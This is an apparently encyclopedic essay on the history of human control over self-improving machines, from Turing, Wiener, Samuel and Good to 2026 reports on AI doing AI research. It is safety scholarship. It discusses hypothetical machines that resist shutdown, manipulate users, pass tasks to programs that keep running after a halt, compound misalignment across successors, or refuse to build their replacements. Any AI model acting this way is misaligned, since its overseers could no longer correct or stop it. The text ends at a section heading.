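# Human command over self-improving machines: how the requirement arose, from Turing and I. J. Good to the 2017 Asilomar principles

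## What the requirement says and how to compare its versions

Human command over self-improving machines is the requirement that people decide whether and how a machine improves itself, set the ends it serves, and can stop it. The name is a label for a long line of thought whose early writers did not use the phrase. Alan Turing touched on the matter in 1951. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) wrote that a machine far cleverer than any person would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, a public list from a conference in California, state that people should choose what to delegate to machines and should strictly control systems that improve themselves.

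The question is relevant in 2026 because the leading laboratories report that AI does a growing share of their AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its first externally released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, in a document quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Anthropic also writes that fully autonomous self-improvement has not arrived, and the outside evaluators METR found that human researchers still control the process at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

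### A machine that designs its successor

Suppose a laboratory has a machine, A, that is good at designing machines. The engineers ask A to design a machine that is even better at design, and get B. They then have B design C, and C designs D. This is called recursive self-improvement, a process in which a system makes itself or its successor more capable, and the result does the same again.

The improvement has to feed back into the ability to improve. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this point to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in the 2000s distinguished growth in a system's capacity to improve from gains at its tasks. A case from March 2026 falls just short of this requirement. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent called Autoresearch speed up the training of Nanochat, a small chatbot. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human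 control?* (2026) reports that the training time fell from just over two hours to 1 hour 48 minutes in two days, and to 1 hour 39 minutes five days after that, without Karpathy's intervention. But Nanochat is about as capable as a language model from 2019 and could not take over Autoresearch's job, so the gains did not feed back into the ability to improve.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word "self" to mean only that the process acts on itself, which doesn't imply that the machine has a self. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this process can be a loop running through a whole research organisation, including people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, so it doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code. People can therefore be inside the loop, and what they do there matters a good deal.

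Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes two kinds of recursion by who does the planning. In "weak" recursion, a technology is an input to making more and better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron tools to make iron. In "strong" recursion, the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own, which as far as the author knows has never happened. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion at the laboratories and almost none of strong recursion. The distinction is useful but probably less sharp than the two names suggest, since a laboratory can hand over the planning gradually.

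Good used "intelligence explosion" to mean the rapid rise in capability that he expected once machines design better machines, but that process could happen without an explosion. If every machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, ten rounds multiply capability by about 2.6. This is ordinary compound growth if every round takes equally long, whereas an explosion requires the growth rate itself to rise. If each gain is only half the previous one (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the total gain never passes about 21 per cent, however many rounds follow.

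Whether it would rise is an open empirical question. The economics paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models an economy where research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. In this model, automation can offset the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find, but growth becomes explosive only if those effects are strong enough. Physical limits, above all on computing power, can also slow progress. But the case for human command does not depend on explosive growth. People can lose control of machine design even if machines improve themselves slowly, though they have less time to notice if the improvement is fast.

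### Why approving the first machine does not settle the tenth

The engineers test machine A for months and approve it. The ninth machine in the line, I, designs the tenth, J, and perhaps nobody at the laboratory has looked closely at either. The engineers based their approval on facts about A, and few of those facts may be true of J.

One reason is that the standard can change. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, compares the process to asking an AI for a child and then asking that child for a child of its own. Each generation is supposed to be better than its parent, but people may also ask it to refine the definition of "better". After a few generations, the resulting machines could be quite unlike the first one.

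Small faults can also add up. Anthropic raises the possibility that the rare misalignment in present models, meaning behaviour their makers did not intend, could compound as models build their successors. Suppose, as an invented example, that each handover had a 95 per cent chance of preserving some safety property, independently of the others. The chance that all nine handovers from A to J would preserve it would be only about 63 per cent. Real faults are unlikely to be independent, and a later machine might repair an earlier one's mistakes, which Anthropic also considers possible.

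A serious reply is that the engineers could approve A *as a designer*, because it builds only machines with the same safeguards. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, quote an influential definition of corrigibility (the property of a system that lets its makers correct it or shut it down, and does not work against them) that includes this condition: a corrigible system may create new agents only if they are corrigible too. If A had that property and never failed to pass it on, approval of A would extend to J. But that approval would then depend on a single judgement, which the engineers make when they know least about J. The computer scientist Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, makes a related point against plans to hand safety research itself to AI. Once people start such a process and take no further part in it, the system they started with is either aligned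 with humanity or not, and they have no later chance to correct it.

So perhaps people should approve every step. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, repeats a common three-way classification of human involvement. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews each update. In a human-on-the-loop system, updates run automatically, while people keep oversight and decide what goes into use. A closed loop has no human intervention. Only a human-in-the-loop system includes a separate human decision for every change between A and J.

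Even that decision can become a formality. Conitzer worries that people will lose track of what is going on and let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge in a bail hearing who may never go against an opaque AI system that has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to a fairly simple system in a familiar setting, engineers will find it harder still to overrule a superhuman machine's judgment about its even more capable successor. Reviewers also run short of time. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck as Claude writes more of it.

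Which decision the person makes also matters. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) proposes that researchers record human involvement in a robot's safe operation separately from human involvement in deciding which changes later versions inherit. A worker who can press the emergency stop has command of the current robot, but someone else, or no person at all, may decide what its successors inherit.

### Three things that "control" can mean

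Even if people keep a real say over every machine in the line, it is unclear what that gives them, because "control" can mean at least three things. The machine may do what people tell it. People may be able to stop or correct it, whatever it would do if left alone. Or its aims may already match theirs, so that it does what they want without waiting for orders, which later writers call value alignment. These are easy to confuse because a good human assistant usually offers all three, but a machine can offer one without the others.

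People can have the power to stop a machine even if it ignores every order and pursues an aim nobody shares, for example if it runs on mains electricity and they control the switch. Turing had this kind of control in mind when he spoke of "turning off the power at strategic moments", in a passage that Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*. The mathematical model of shutdown in *Human Control* also allows for a human command that halts the machine directly, whether or not the machine decides to obey.

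Suppose a machine runs an electricity network and follows every instruction, but has passed some of its tasks to other programs. When told to halt, it halts, but the other programs carry on. This is why Carey and Everitt separate the machine's decision to obey from the event of shutdown, and use the word "obedience" only when shutdown follows. Suppose instead that everything halts, the city goes dark, and nobody dares to give the order again. The machine has become indispensable without ever disobeying. Its obedience is also no evidence of its aims, since it would carry out a ruinous order as readily as a sensible one.

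Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, asked for matching aims when he wrote of giving machines "the aim of serving human beings". Matching aims can also exist on their own. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that first manipulates its user and then does the opposite of whatever the user requests about shutting down. Because it has worked out what the user really values, it still shuts down whenever that would be better for the user. When it comes to shutting down, the chatbot acts perfectly in the user's interests, but it takes no orders and the user cannot stop it by asking.

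Carey and Everitt's own standard for control requires more than any one of these. The machine must shut down when told to, the person must ask for shutdown whenever it is needed, and shutting down must do no net harm. They prove that when all three conditions hold, people are on average no worse off than under a neutral baseline. The condition on the person is surprising, and Conitzer's deferential judge would fail it. Carey and Everitt admit that deciding when shutdown is "needed" requires knowing what people truly value, and that anyone who could program that into a machine would have much less need to give it instructions. Their proof does not show how to meet the three conditions.

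### Questions to put to each version

Statements of the requirement from different decades sound more alike than they are. To compare them, a reader can ask what each one requires, whom it binds, what danger it addresses, what reason its author gives, and what kind of statement it is.

What a version requires depends partly on which of the three senses of control it uses. It also depends on scope, because a rule about how a machine behaves in use may not cover the design of its successor.

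The duty can fall on the machine, its designer, the laboratory or the state, and a small game from Conitzer shows why the choice matters. Two laboratories each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a laboratory a benefit of 1 and does damage *r* to both, and the damage adds up if both start. Let *r* be 3/4. If neither starts, each gets 0. If both start, each gets 1 − 3/2 = −1/2. If only one starts, it gets 1/4 and the other gets −3/4. Each laboratory therefore does better by starting, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had started. A rule that binds only one laboratory makes that laboratory worse off, while a rule that binds both makes both better off. At *r* = 3/2 the problem disappears, because starting then hurts even the laboratory that starts. Some people at a meeting Conitzer attended rejected this Prisoner's Dilemma picture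 altogether, and his own variants show how much the result depends on the assumed risk.

The dangers also differ, and a remedy for one can make another worse. The physicist Max Tegmark, cited in the Hindustan Times article, fears that machines could displace people as decision-makers, stop caring about humanity, or give supreme power to whoever builds them first. Obedience would help against a machine that acts against human instructions, but an obedient machine is dangerous in the hands of a would-be dictator.

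An author may want human command because it leads to good results, or because people are entitled to decide their own affairs even when they decide badly. These reasons lead to different judgments of the manipulative chatbot. It serves its user's interests, so someone who cares only about results has little reason to object. But if the user simply wants to be the one who decides, Carey and Everitt calculate that the chatbot does worse than a machine that had shut down.

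Finally, versions with similar wording can be different kinds of statement. "People will stay in control" is a prediction, and events can prove it false. "The machine will be a blessing, provided people stay in control" states a condition, and the statement may be true even if nobody meets that condition. "Build the machine so that it halts on command" is a design rule, which is of little use if no engineer knows how to follow it. "No laboratory may run a self-improving system without strict control" is a public norm, which a laboratory can break without showing that it was wrong. Good's clause about docility is a condition, so it gives no assurance that the machine will be docile.

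## Turing, Wiener and Samuel: can people stay masters of a thinking machine? (1951 to 1960)

Two ideas from literature circulated before Turing and Wiener took up the question. The English writer Samuel Butler contributed the idea that machines could be dangerous. In June 1863, while farming sheep in New Zealand, he warned in a Christchurch newspaper that machines were evolving and called for their destruction, according to Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*, which reposts an Ars Technica report. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country whose people destroyed their advanced machines because they feared the machines would come to dominate them.

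In Isaac Asimov's robot stories of the 1940s, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that first law, and it must protect itself when the first two laws allow. Because obedience ranks second, human command depends on the robot's judgment. The robot must refuse an order if it concludes that the order would hurt someone. A robot guarding a child, for example, might refuse an order to switch itself off. Asimov was writing fiction and did not have to explain how anyone would build the idea of harm into a machine.

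### Turing's forecast

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk for a BBC discussion programme, Turing questioned the commonplace that nobody can make a machine think. He described a machine that learns from experience. A schoolmaster would teach it using two keys, one to signal pleasure and the other pain, and would know nothing of its inner workings, to rule out cheating. A mechanic could return the machine to an earlier state if he suspected a fault. The machine would record its choices and their results, and consult similar cases before choosing again. When those cases disagreed, it would at first follow a crude rule, such as a majority vote. Turing thought that late in its education the machine would probably have investigated how to settle such disagreements and might arrive at a better rule. It would then be improving part of its own method, though he did not suggest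 that it would design a successor.

Turing then asked his listeners to assume that such machines were possible and consider the consequences. He said that machine thinking would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

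The premises do not quite support that "therefore". Greater intelligence, unlimited life and good conversation might make machines able to take control, but Turing gave no reason why they would try or why people would let them. He also did not say what would happen to the schoolmaster's two keys, which would leave people some control over the machine if they still worked. Perhaps people would willingly hand over one decision after another to the better thinker, which would complete the argument, but Turing did not say this in the talk.

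Turing (1951) mentioned the off switch in a different talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May. He said that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at the right moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He mentioned the switch only as a concession and did not recommend it as a safeguard.

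He placed this passage among what he called the irrational arguments against thinking machines, as one of the features that make the idea unpleasant, but he still took the danger seriously. He noted that pigs or rats might also supersede us one day, but that nobody worries about this because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, and it was "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

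In both talks, therefore, Turing made predictions but proposed no rule for what people should do. He expected machines to take control, or at least to humble people who managed to keep control. He also did not ask whether a machine might act to keep its power on, a possibility that researchers studied in the 2010s with formal models of an off switch.

His more lasting contribution to the question was probably a reply to Ada Lovelace. In the nineteenth century she had written that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Many people drew the reassuring conclusion that a machine can never escape its makers' control. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) shows that the first three speakers in the series each took a different view of her remark. The physicist Douglas Hartree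 accepted it, saying that the machine carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". The mathematician Max Newman had reservations, because even a moderately long program can lead to calculations that its author cannot predict.

Turing agreed that a machine does only what people order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault. But he said people can give an order without knowing its consequences. He compared this to planting a seed, which grows whether or not the gardener understands germination.

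### Why Wiener thought the switch could come too late

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a *Science* article based on a December 1959 lecture, Wiener (1960) also argued against the idea that a machine must always remain open to human interference. He wrote that people often infer this from the assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put in.

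Wiener's first piece of evidence was a program that played checkers. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by giving fixed weights to factors such as pieces won or lost and freedom of movement, then plays the move with the highest score. An opponent who finds a trick that beats it can use the same trick again. A learning program periodically reviews its past games and calculates which weights would have fitted the wins best. In an invented example, the program starts with a weight of 3 for pieces and 1 for mobility, and the record shows that it often lost after grabbing pieces and getting stuck. It might then change both weights to 2, without a programmer entering those numbers. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such machines could clearly beat the person who had programmed them. He concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control"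 of their makers.

But this conclusion fails to distinguish between two kinds of control, predicting what a machine will do and being able to stop it. A programmer who cannot foresee the machine's next move can still turn it off. The checkers evidence shows that a machine can surprise its maker, which is harmless in checkers.

Wiener therefore also needed an argument about speed. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act much faster than people, so people may understand what a machine did only long after it has finished. He granted that people might be able to understand any machine "sooner or later", but understanding that comes too late doesn't help, just as a driver may see a wall and still hit it before he can brake. This can happen even if the machine is no more intelligent than its makers, as long as it is fast enough.

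The third step is that people may have a switch that works and not know when to use it. People steer by feedback, which means they act, observe the result and adjust. Wiener compared people who lack this feedback to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his body. Wiener did not mention Turing, but this is a good answer to Turing's idea of turning off the power "at strategic moments", because the hard part is knowing which moments those are.

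A simple inequality captures the point. Let *T* be the time from the start of a harmful course of action to the moment when nobody can undo the damage. Let *u* be the time people need to notice and understand what is happening, and *s* the time they need to stop the machine. They can prevent the harm only if

*u* + *s* < *T*.

A better switch reduces only *s*, the time it takes to turn the machine off. If engineers need three days to work out what a program is doing and the program does its damage in one, switching it off in a millisecond instead of a minute makes no difference. Faster machines reduce *T*, the time before the damage is done, and learning machines probably increase *u*, the time needed to understand what the machine is doing, because their designers no longer effectively understand many of the steps by which they reach their conclusions.

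Wiener turned last to the purposes people give machines. If people cannot correct a machine in time, it will carry out a mistaken request in full. He compared such machines to the magic in old tales, which grants requests literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son in a factory accident. Wiener also imagined a learning machine that decides when to press the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. Its makers, however careful, would have to use war games instead, and if the rules for winning differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the nation.

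Wiener therefore concluded that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started "had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. They still have time to think about that purpose before they start the machine.

Wiener's statement is closer to a requirement than anything in Turing, but it applies only to machines whose action is too fast and too irrevocable for people to step in. One of his own examples fits that condition badly. He described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner had those six months to notice the surplus, and could have saved himself by counting the bottles in his warehouse once a week. The war machine is a much better example, since nobody can take back a missile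 after launch.

The condition also leaves people the option of not running machines they cannot interrupt. Wiener came close to proposing this when he wrote that human understanding should develop in step with the performance of machines, and rejected the "naive assumption" that rushing ahead with new powers is always better. But he set no limit on speed and named nobody to enforce one.

Wiener's standard of being "quite sure" is also hard to meet, and he offered no test for it. The father in *The Monkey's Paw* knew exactly what he was asking for, but he left out a condition so obvious that he would never have thought to state it. Rechecking the wish before making it might not have helped him.

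Wiener came close to discussing a machine that designs its successor. He described levels of machines, in which those at the lowest level follow a fixed policy and those at the next improve their policy by learning. He saw no foreseeable limit to the number of levels people could build. He thought the brain had the advantage for the time being because of its "capacity to modify itself into a new machine". If a machine acquired that capacity, its purpose would also have to survive each modification.

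### The clever slave

Wiener also had an argument that does not depend on speed. His point was that slavery, besides being cruel, contradicts itself. People want a slave to be both intelligent, so that he can help with their tasks, and subservient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", he wrote. A Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman, he thought, must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes. Wiener thought that the catastrophe Butler had foreseen would come nearer as machines came to operate at a higher level.

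Wiener's comparison with the Greek slave assumes that machines have wants that conflict with their master's, which he had not shown. The slave presumably wanted things that his master did not want for him, beginning with his freedom, and his intelligence was a threat because he could use it to get them. Without those wants, the conflict is harder to see. A servant whose only wish was for his master's wishes to be met would become more helpful as he became cleverer, and there is no obvious point at which he would have to turn against his master. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, wrote of a similar aim of service in 1959. Nobody knew how to build such a servant, but the idea contains no contradiction.

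Wiener could reply that even a perfectly loyal Greek slave can come to dominate his master's actions. Suppose the Roman asks him every morning whether to sell the grain and which senator to trust. The Greek answers honestly, and the Roman always follows his advice because it is always better than his own judgment. After a year, the Roman still gives every order in the house but makes few of the decisions himself. This fits Wiener's wording, since he wrote that the slave dominated his master's actions, not that he escaped. Conitzer's deferential judge is in much the same position as the Roman.

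On this reading the argument is stronger, but it no longer shows a contradiction. The Roman still chooses his goal, which is to be rich, and the Greek achieves it for him. He can also refuse the advice if he is willing to accept the consequences. How much command he has depends on how well he can still tell good advice from bad. Wiener's sentence is about *complete* intelligence and *complete* subservience, so it leaves open how much of each people could have together.

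The slave example also fits poorly with the bottle factory. The slave is dangerous because he is clever enough to act against his orders, whereas the factory is dangerous because it follows its orders exactly and cannot detect when its owner would no longer want the result. A sensible human manager would stop the line when the warehouse was full, despite the order to make as many bottles as possible. So the factory needed more freedom to depart from its instructions, while the Roman would have wanted his slave to have less. Wiener treated both as cases of people losing their mastery, but an engineer who guards against one may make the other more likely.

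### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM was well placed to answer Wiener, because he had written a checkers program of the kind Wiener used as evidence. A photograph in Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) shows him playing against it in 1959. *Science* published his reply on 16 September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives extracts. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he argued, only what people put into it comes out. Any intentions it seems to have are those the programmer specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer".

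This is a good answer to the comparison with slavery, at least if a slave is dangerous because he has wants of his own. It also shows how limited the checkers program was. The program changed the weights on a list of factors that its author had given it, and Wiener had conceded that this list might be rigid. It played only checkers and did nothing to prevent anyone from ending a game.

But Samuel's reply hardly addresses Wiener's argument about purposes. The word "intentions" can mean what the programmer wrote down or what he wanted, and Wiener worried that these might differ. The bottle factory has no will and does what its programmer specified, as Samuel described, but the owner still goes bankrupt. The same is true of most of Wiener's magical examples, such as the monkey's paw, which only grants wishes. An exception is the genie in the *Arabian Nights* who has vowed to kill the fisherman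 who frees him. That genie does have a will, and Samuel was right to object to it as a picture of a machine.

Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" partly support Wiener's argument. Suppose a programmer tells a machine to produce as many bottles as possible and gives it rules for working out how. The machine may derive the further aims of buying up sand and running the furnace all night. The programmer specified the rules but may not have foreseen these aims, and might object to them. If a machine without a will derives and carries out such aims faster than anyone can check them, the problem of timing remains.

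Nine years earlier, Turing had accepted Samuel's premise that machines do only what people order. He did not accept the reassurance Samuel drew from it, because he denied that people always know what they have ordered.

Samuel also argued that anyone who disagreed with him had to believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Turing would not have found the second option very alarming. He thought that if the brain is a kind of machine, a suitably programmed computer could behave like one. He wrote that either the feeling of free will is an illusion, or people have free will but no one can tell from their behaviour. In both cases a machine could behave as if it had a will, and its behaviour is what matters to someone trying to stop it.

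Wiener and Samuel were closer on this subject than their exchange suggests. In draft comments sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) quoted with approval Wiener's view from the early 1950s that the dangers of machines were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" and did not come from any independent will. He contrasted this with what he called Wiener's later, "almost paranoid" obsession with the dangers of automation. Yet most of Wiener's 1960 article is compatible with the earlier view, because a badly chosen purpose is one of our own shortcomings. Only the comparison with the slave departs from it. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener again located the danger in people and described it as "essentially intellectual laziness".

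Both men blamed people for what might go wrong, but they disagreed about whether people would catch their own mistakes in time. If people usually do, ordinary good programming is enough, and they can give machines more work without much worry. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and thought that some difficult problems should "in all justice" go to machines. But if people often don't catch their mistakes in time, whoever starts a fast machine has to examine its purpose beforehand, and may have to leave it switched off.

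By 1981 Samuel had concluded that Wiener's fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers had done a great deal of good. He also noted that people had mainly used them to store and process information. Their good record was a fair point against anyone who had predicted an early disaster, but it is weak evidence about the machines Wiener warned of, which would learn and would act too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to stop them.

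## I. J. Good, 1951 to 1965: from an aim of service to a docile machine

Wiener and Samuel argued about a checkers program that adjusted its own weights, but I. J. Good was more interested in a machine that could design a better machine. According to *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, by the filmmaker James Barrat, Good was Turing's chief statistician for much of the war at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where the two men played chess and talked about intelligent machines. Good wrote about such machines in 1951, 1959, 1962 and 1965. He became more definite about what would happen, but his view of what people should ask of the machine kept changing.

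### What the 1951 note contains

When Good predicted an "explosive development in science" in 1962, he cited two of his earlier works, an IBM report and a note from 1951. He cited the note again in 1965 for the "intelligence explosion". The note, Good (1951), is a review in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books* of Douglas Hartree's introduction to calculating machines. Hartree, a physicist, told BBC listeners that same year that computers follow their instructions blindly.

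Near the end of the review, Good discussed whether machines would ever "think for themselves", a question Hartree had called "exciting". Good took the phrase to mean handling symbols in an unpredictable but useful way. He thought this required a suitable program and some random numbers, so even machines designed before 1948 could presumably do it. A machine that was nearly human, or perhaps superhuman, "could become a modern oracle", he wrote. He added that if a machine could do its own programming, it would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to being his superior.

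Good did not describe an intelligence explosion in the review. He did not suggest that a machine that programs itself would become a better programmer and then reprogram itself again. Without that repetition, it might overtake people and then stop improving. He also did not ask who would control the oracle. Perhaps he later saw self-programming as the origin of the explosion, but his citations make the idea look several years older than the text supports.

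### An aim, given once (1959)

The explosion does appear in Good's IBM lecture, which he gave in December 1958 and IBM issued the following June. Most of the lecture concerns the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to form concepts such as "square" and "circle". Good turned only at the end to a machine good enough to design a better one, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. He said that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. People would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. The result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on "how the problem is handled by the machines". He concluded that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

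In this picture people act only once, before the explosion, when they give the machines an aim. After that the outcome depends on the machines. Good said nothing about stopping them, and seems to have assumed that nobody would interrupt them. Wiener took a similar position a year later, but only for machines that nobody can interrupt in time.

In the lecture, Good also defined learning in a way that helps explain why an aim might survive a long series of improvements, though he did not connect the two passages. He said that an organisation with an aim learns if it uses experience to improve its procedure for achieving that aim. Its method of modifying the procedure is itself a procedure, of "type II", which the organisation can also improve, and so on upwards.

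Suppose a medical machine aims to keep patients well and uses a table that matches symptoms to treatments. When a treatment fails and the machine corrects the table, it learns. If it then finds that it has been correcting the table too hastily, after single cases, and begins to wait for ten, it has improved its method of learning. Both the table and the method have changed, but the aim has not, because either change is an improvement only if it helps keep patients well.

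This reassurance rests only on Good's definition of "learning", which excludes changes to the aim, but such changes could still happen. A machine that designs a separate successor also has to build the aim into it, and may do so badly.

Good did not explain how to give a machine the aim of service. He discussed training by reinforcement, in which the trainer rewards correct responses. He also said that the hard part of designing automata is to express in conscious terms what people do unconsciously. People can recognise a man's face, for example, without being able to draw it. Most people can likewise recognise good service without being able to define it. They could reward the machine whenever they saw good service, but they would not know whether it had acquired the aim of serving them or of getting the reward.

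Good was also concerned about the pace of change. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 13 to 30 years to develop (20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½). He thought an artificial brain would probably be of little use until it was close to a "critical size", and that a great many very good ones would follow very soon afterwards. He valued simulating intelligence on ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

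### Motives, robots and the United Nations (1962)

Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good described how people might reach that point. He thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby for many times the expense, and one that matched the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

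Good now wrote of machines that were "properly 'motivated'". He thought they could make useful political and economic suggestions, and would need to, because their own success would cause problems. Eliminating disease would lead to overpopulation, and the efficient robots they designed would put people out of work. He considered the objection that a machine cannot have motives because it feels neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive, and that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain. The missile example answers the objection well, but it doesn't explain the word "properly", because a missile can pursue the wrong target as steadily as the right one.

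The essay also describes low-grade robots that would take orders from people. Good thought that the main machines would probably do these robots' thinking for them and stay in constant contact with their bodies. People's command of the robots would therefore depend on whether the main machines obeyed. If a householder told a robot to stop, the order would go to a main machine, and the robot would stop only if that machine complied.

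Good wrote that sooner or later there should be only one of those main machines, or oracles, under the control of the United Nations, because otherwise the machines might come into conflict. He had not mentioned a human authority in 1951 or 1959. The danger he described had also changed, from machines exterminating people to machines fighting one another.

His next paragraph undermines the plan. If America and Russia built the first two machines, he wrote, the machines could meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He called this a possible route to world government. But the machines would then have decided who governs the world, and Good did not say when or how the United Nations would take charge of the result. He ended the passage with "Oracles of the world unite!", so he may not have been entirely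 serious.

Good also considered a machine too selfish to design a better one that would replace it. He suggested letting such a machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. This solves the problem that concerned him, that the explosion might not happen. But people should probably be least willing to let a machine grow if it is selfish enough to refuse such a request. Its refusal would have been a warning about its motives, and would also have slowed the explosion.

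### The argument of 1965

Good's best-known paper on the subject grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and he amended it for the last time in May 1964. The famous argument takes up only a few lines. Set out in steps, and with one step that he left unstated, the case that Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. This is a definition.
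2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine could design one better than itself. (Good left this step out.)
5. The better machine could do the same, and so on. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
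6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The move from step 4 to step 5 is less certain than "unquestionably" suggests, because the gains may shrink from one machine to the next. There may also be a ceiling on machine intelligence. Good allowed for one in 1962, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none. His 1965 definition starts from a machine already far above any human, but a ceiling just above that machine would still prevent the explosion.

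The docility condition enters only at step 6, and the first five steps do not depend on it, so on Good's account the explosion would happen whether or not the machine was docile. People could not count on a defiant machine to stay the same while they decided how to respond.

If the machine did not tell people how to control it, Good's conclusion could be false, because they would still need to invent a means of control. They might also lose the chance to invent anything more, which would make the machine their last invention even if they still needed others.

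### Two readings of "docile"

The word "docile" can mean obedient, in which case the machine explains how people can control it because they order it to. But "docile enough to tell us" can also mean that the machine is willing to disclose how people can control it, whether or not it obeys their other orders.

Suppose a machine refuses half the work its owners give it but, when asked how they could stop it, truthfully answers that cutting a certain cable would shut it down and that it couldn't prevent this. The machine is disobedient, but its owners now have a means of controlling it. Suppose another machine carries out every order, but its owners never find out what they could do if it stopped obeying. They then have no means of control beyond its obedience.

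The word "keep" probably explains why Good thought it worth asking an already obedient machine how to control it. He expected the machine to learn from experience, and a machine that learns may not remain obedient. On this interpretation, Good wanted people to ask the machine, while it still obeyed, for a method of control that would continue to work if it stopped obeying.

This also gives a meaning to "enough". Wiener had compared the machine to a clever slave to argue that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. Good's condition does not require complete subservience. A machine could disobey on many other matters and still meet it, as long as it answered this one question honestly and sufficiently.

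However, a machine's willingness to answer is no use if it doesn't know the answer. In his IBM lecture, Good recalled that one of the best breast-stroke swimmers at his old school, though exceptionally intelligent, could not put his swimming into words. An ultraintelligent machine might be equally unable to explain itself. Good thought the first one would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry and learn through reinforcement, much as a child does. He expected his own theory of the brain to explain the machine's behaviour only "partly". So the machine might be obedient and candid and still be unable to say what would keep it under control. By definition it would be better at studying itself than any human investigator, but it might still fail.

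Barrat takes Good to mean that people will not know how to control the machine at all and will have to learn how from the machine. Good's wording also allows another reading, in which people have methods that work when they first switch the machine on and need its advice only when it outgrows those methods. This reading would fit his remark that the instructor will at first teach the machine and the machine will later teach the instructor.

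Either way, much of the work has passed from people to the machine since the 1959 IBM lecture. People had to supply an aim then, but by 1965 the machine has to supply the method of control. Good may not have seen this as a change of view, because a machine with the aim of serving people would usually tell them how to control it if they asked. But it might refuse if it judged that they would misuse the answer, which would satisfy the 1959 sentence but not the 1965 one.

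### Must the successors be docile too?

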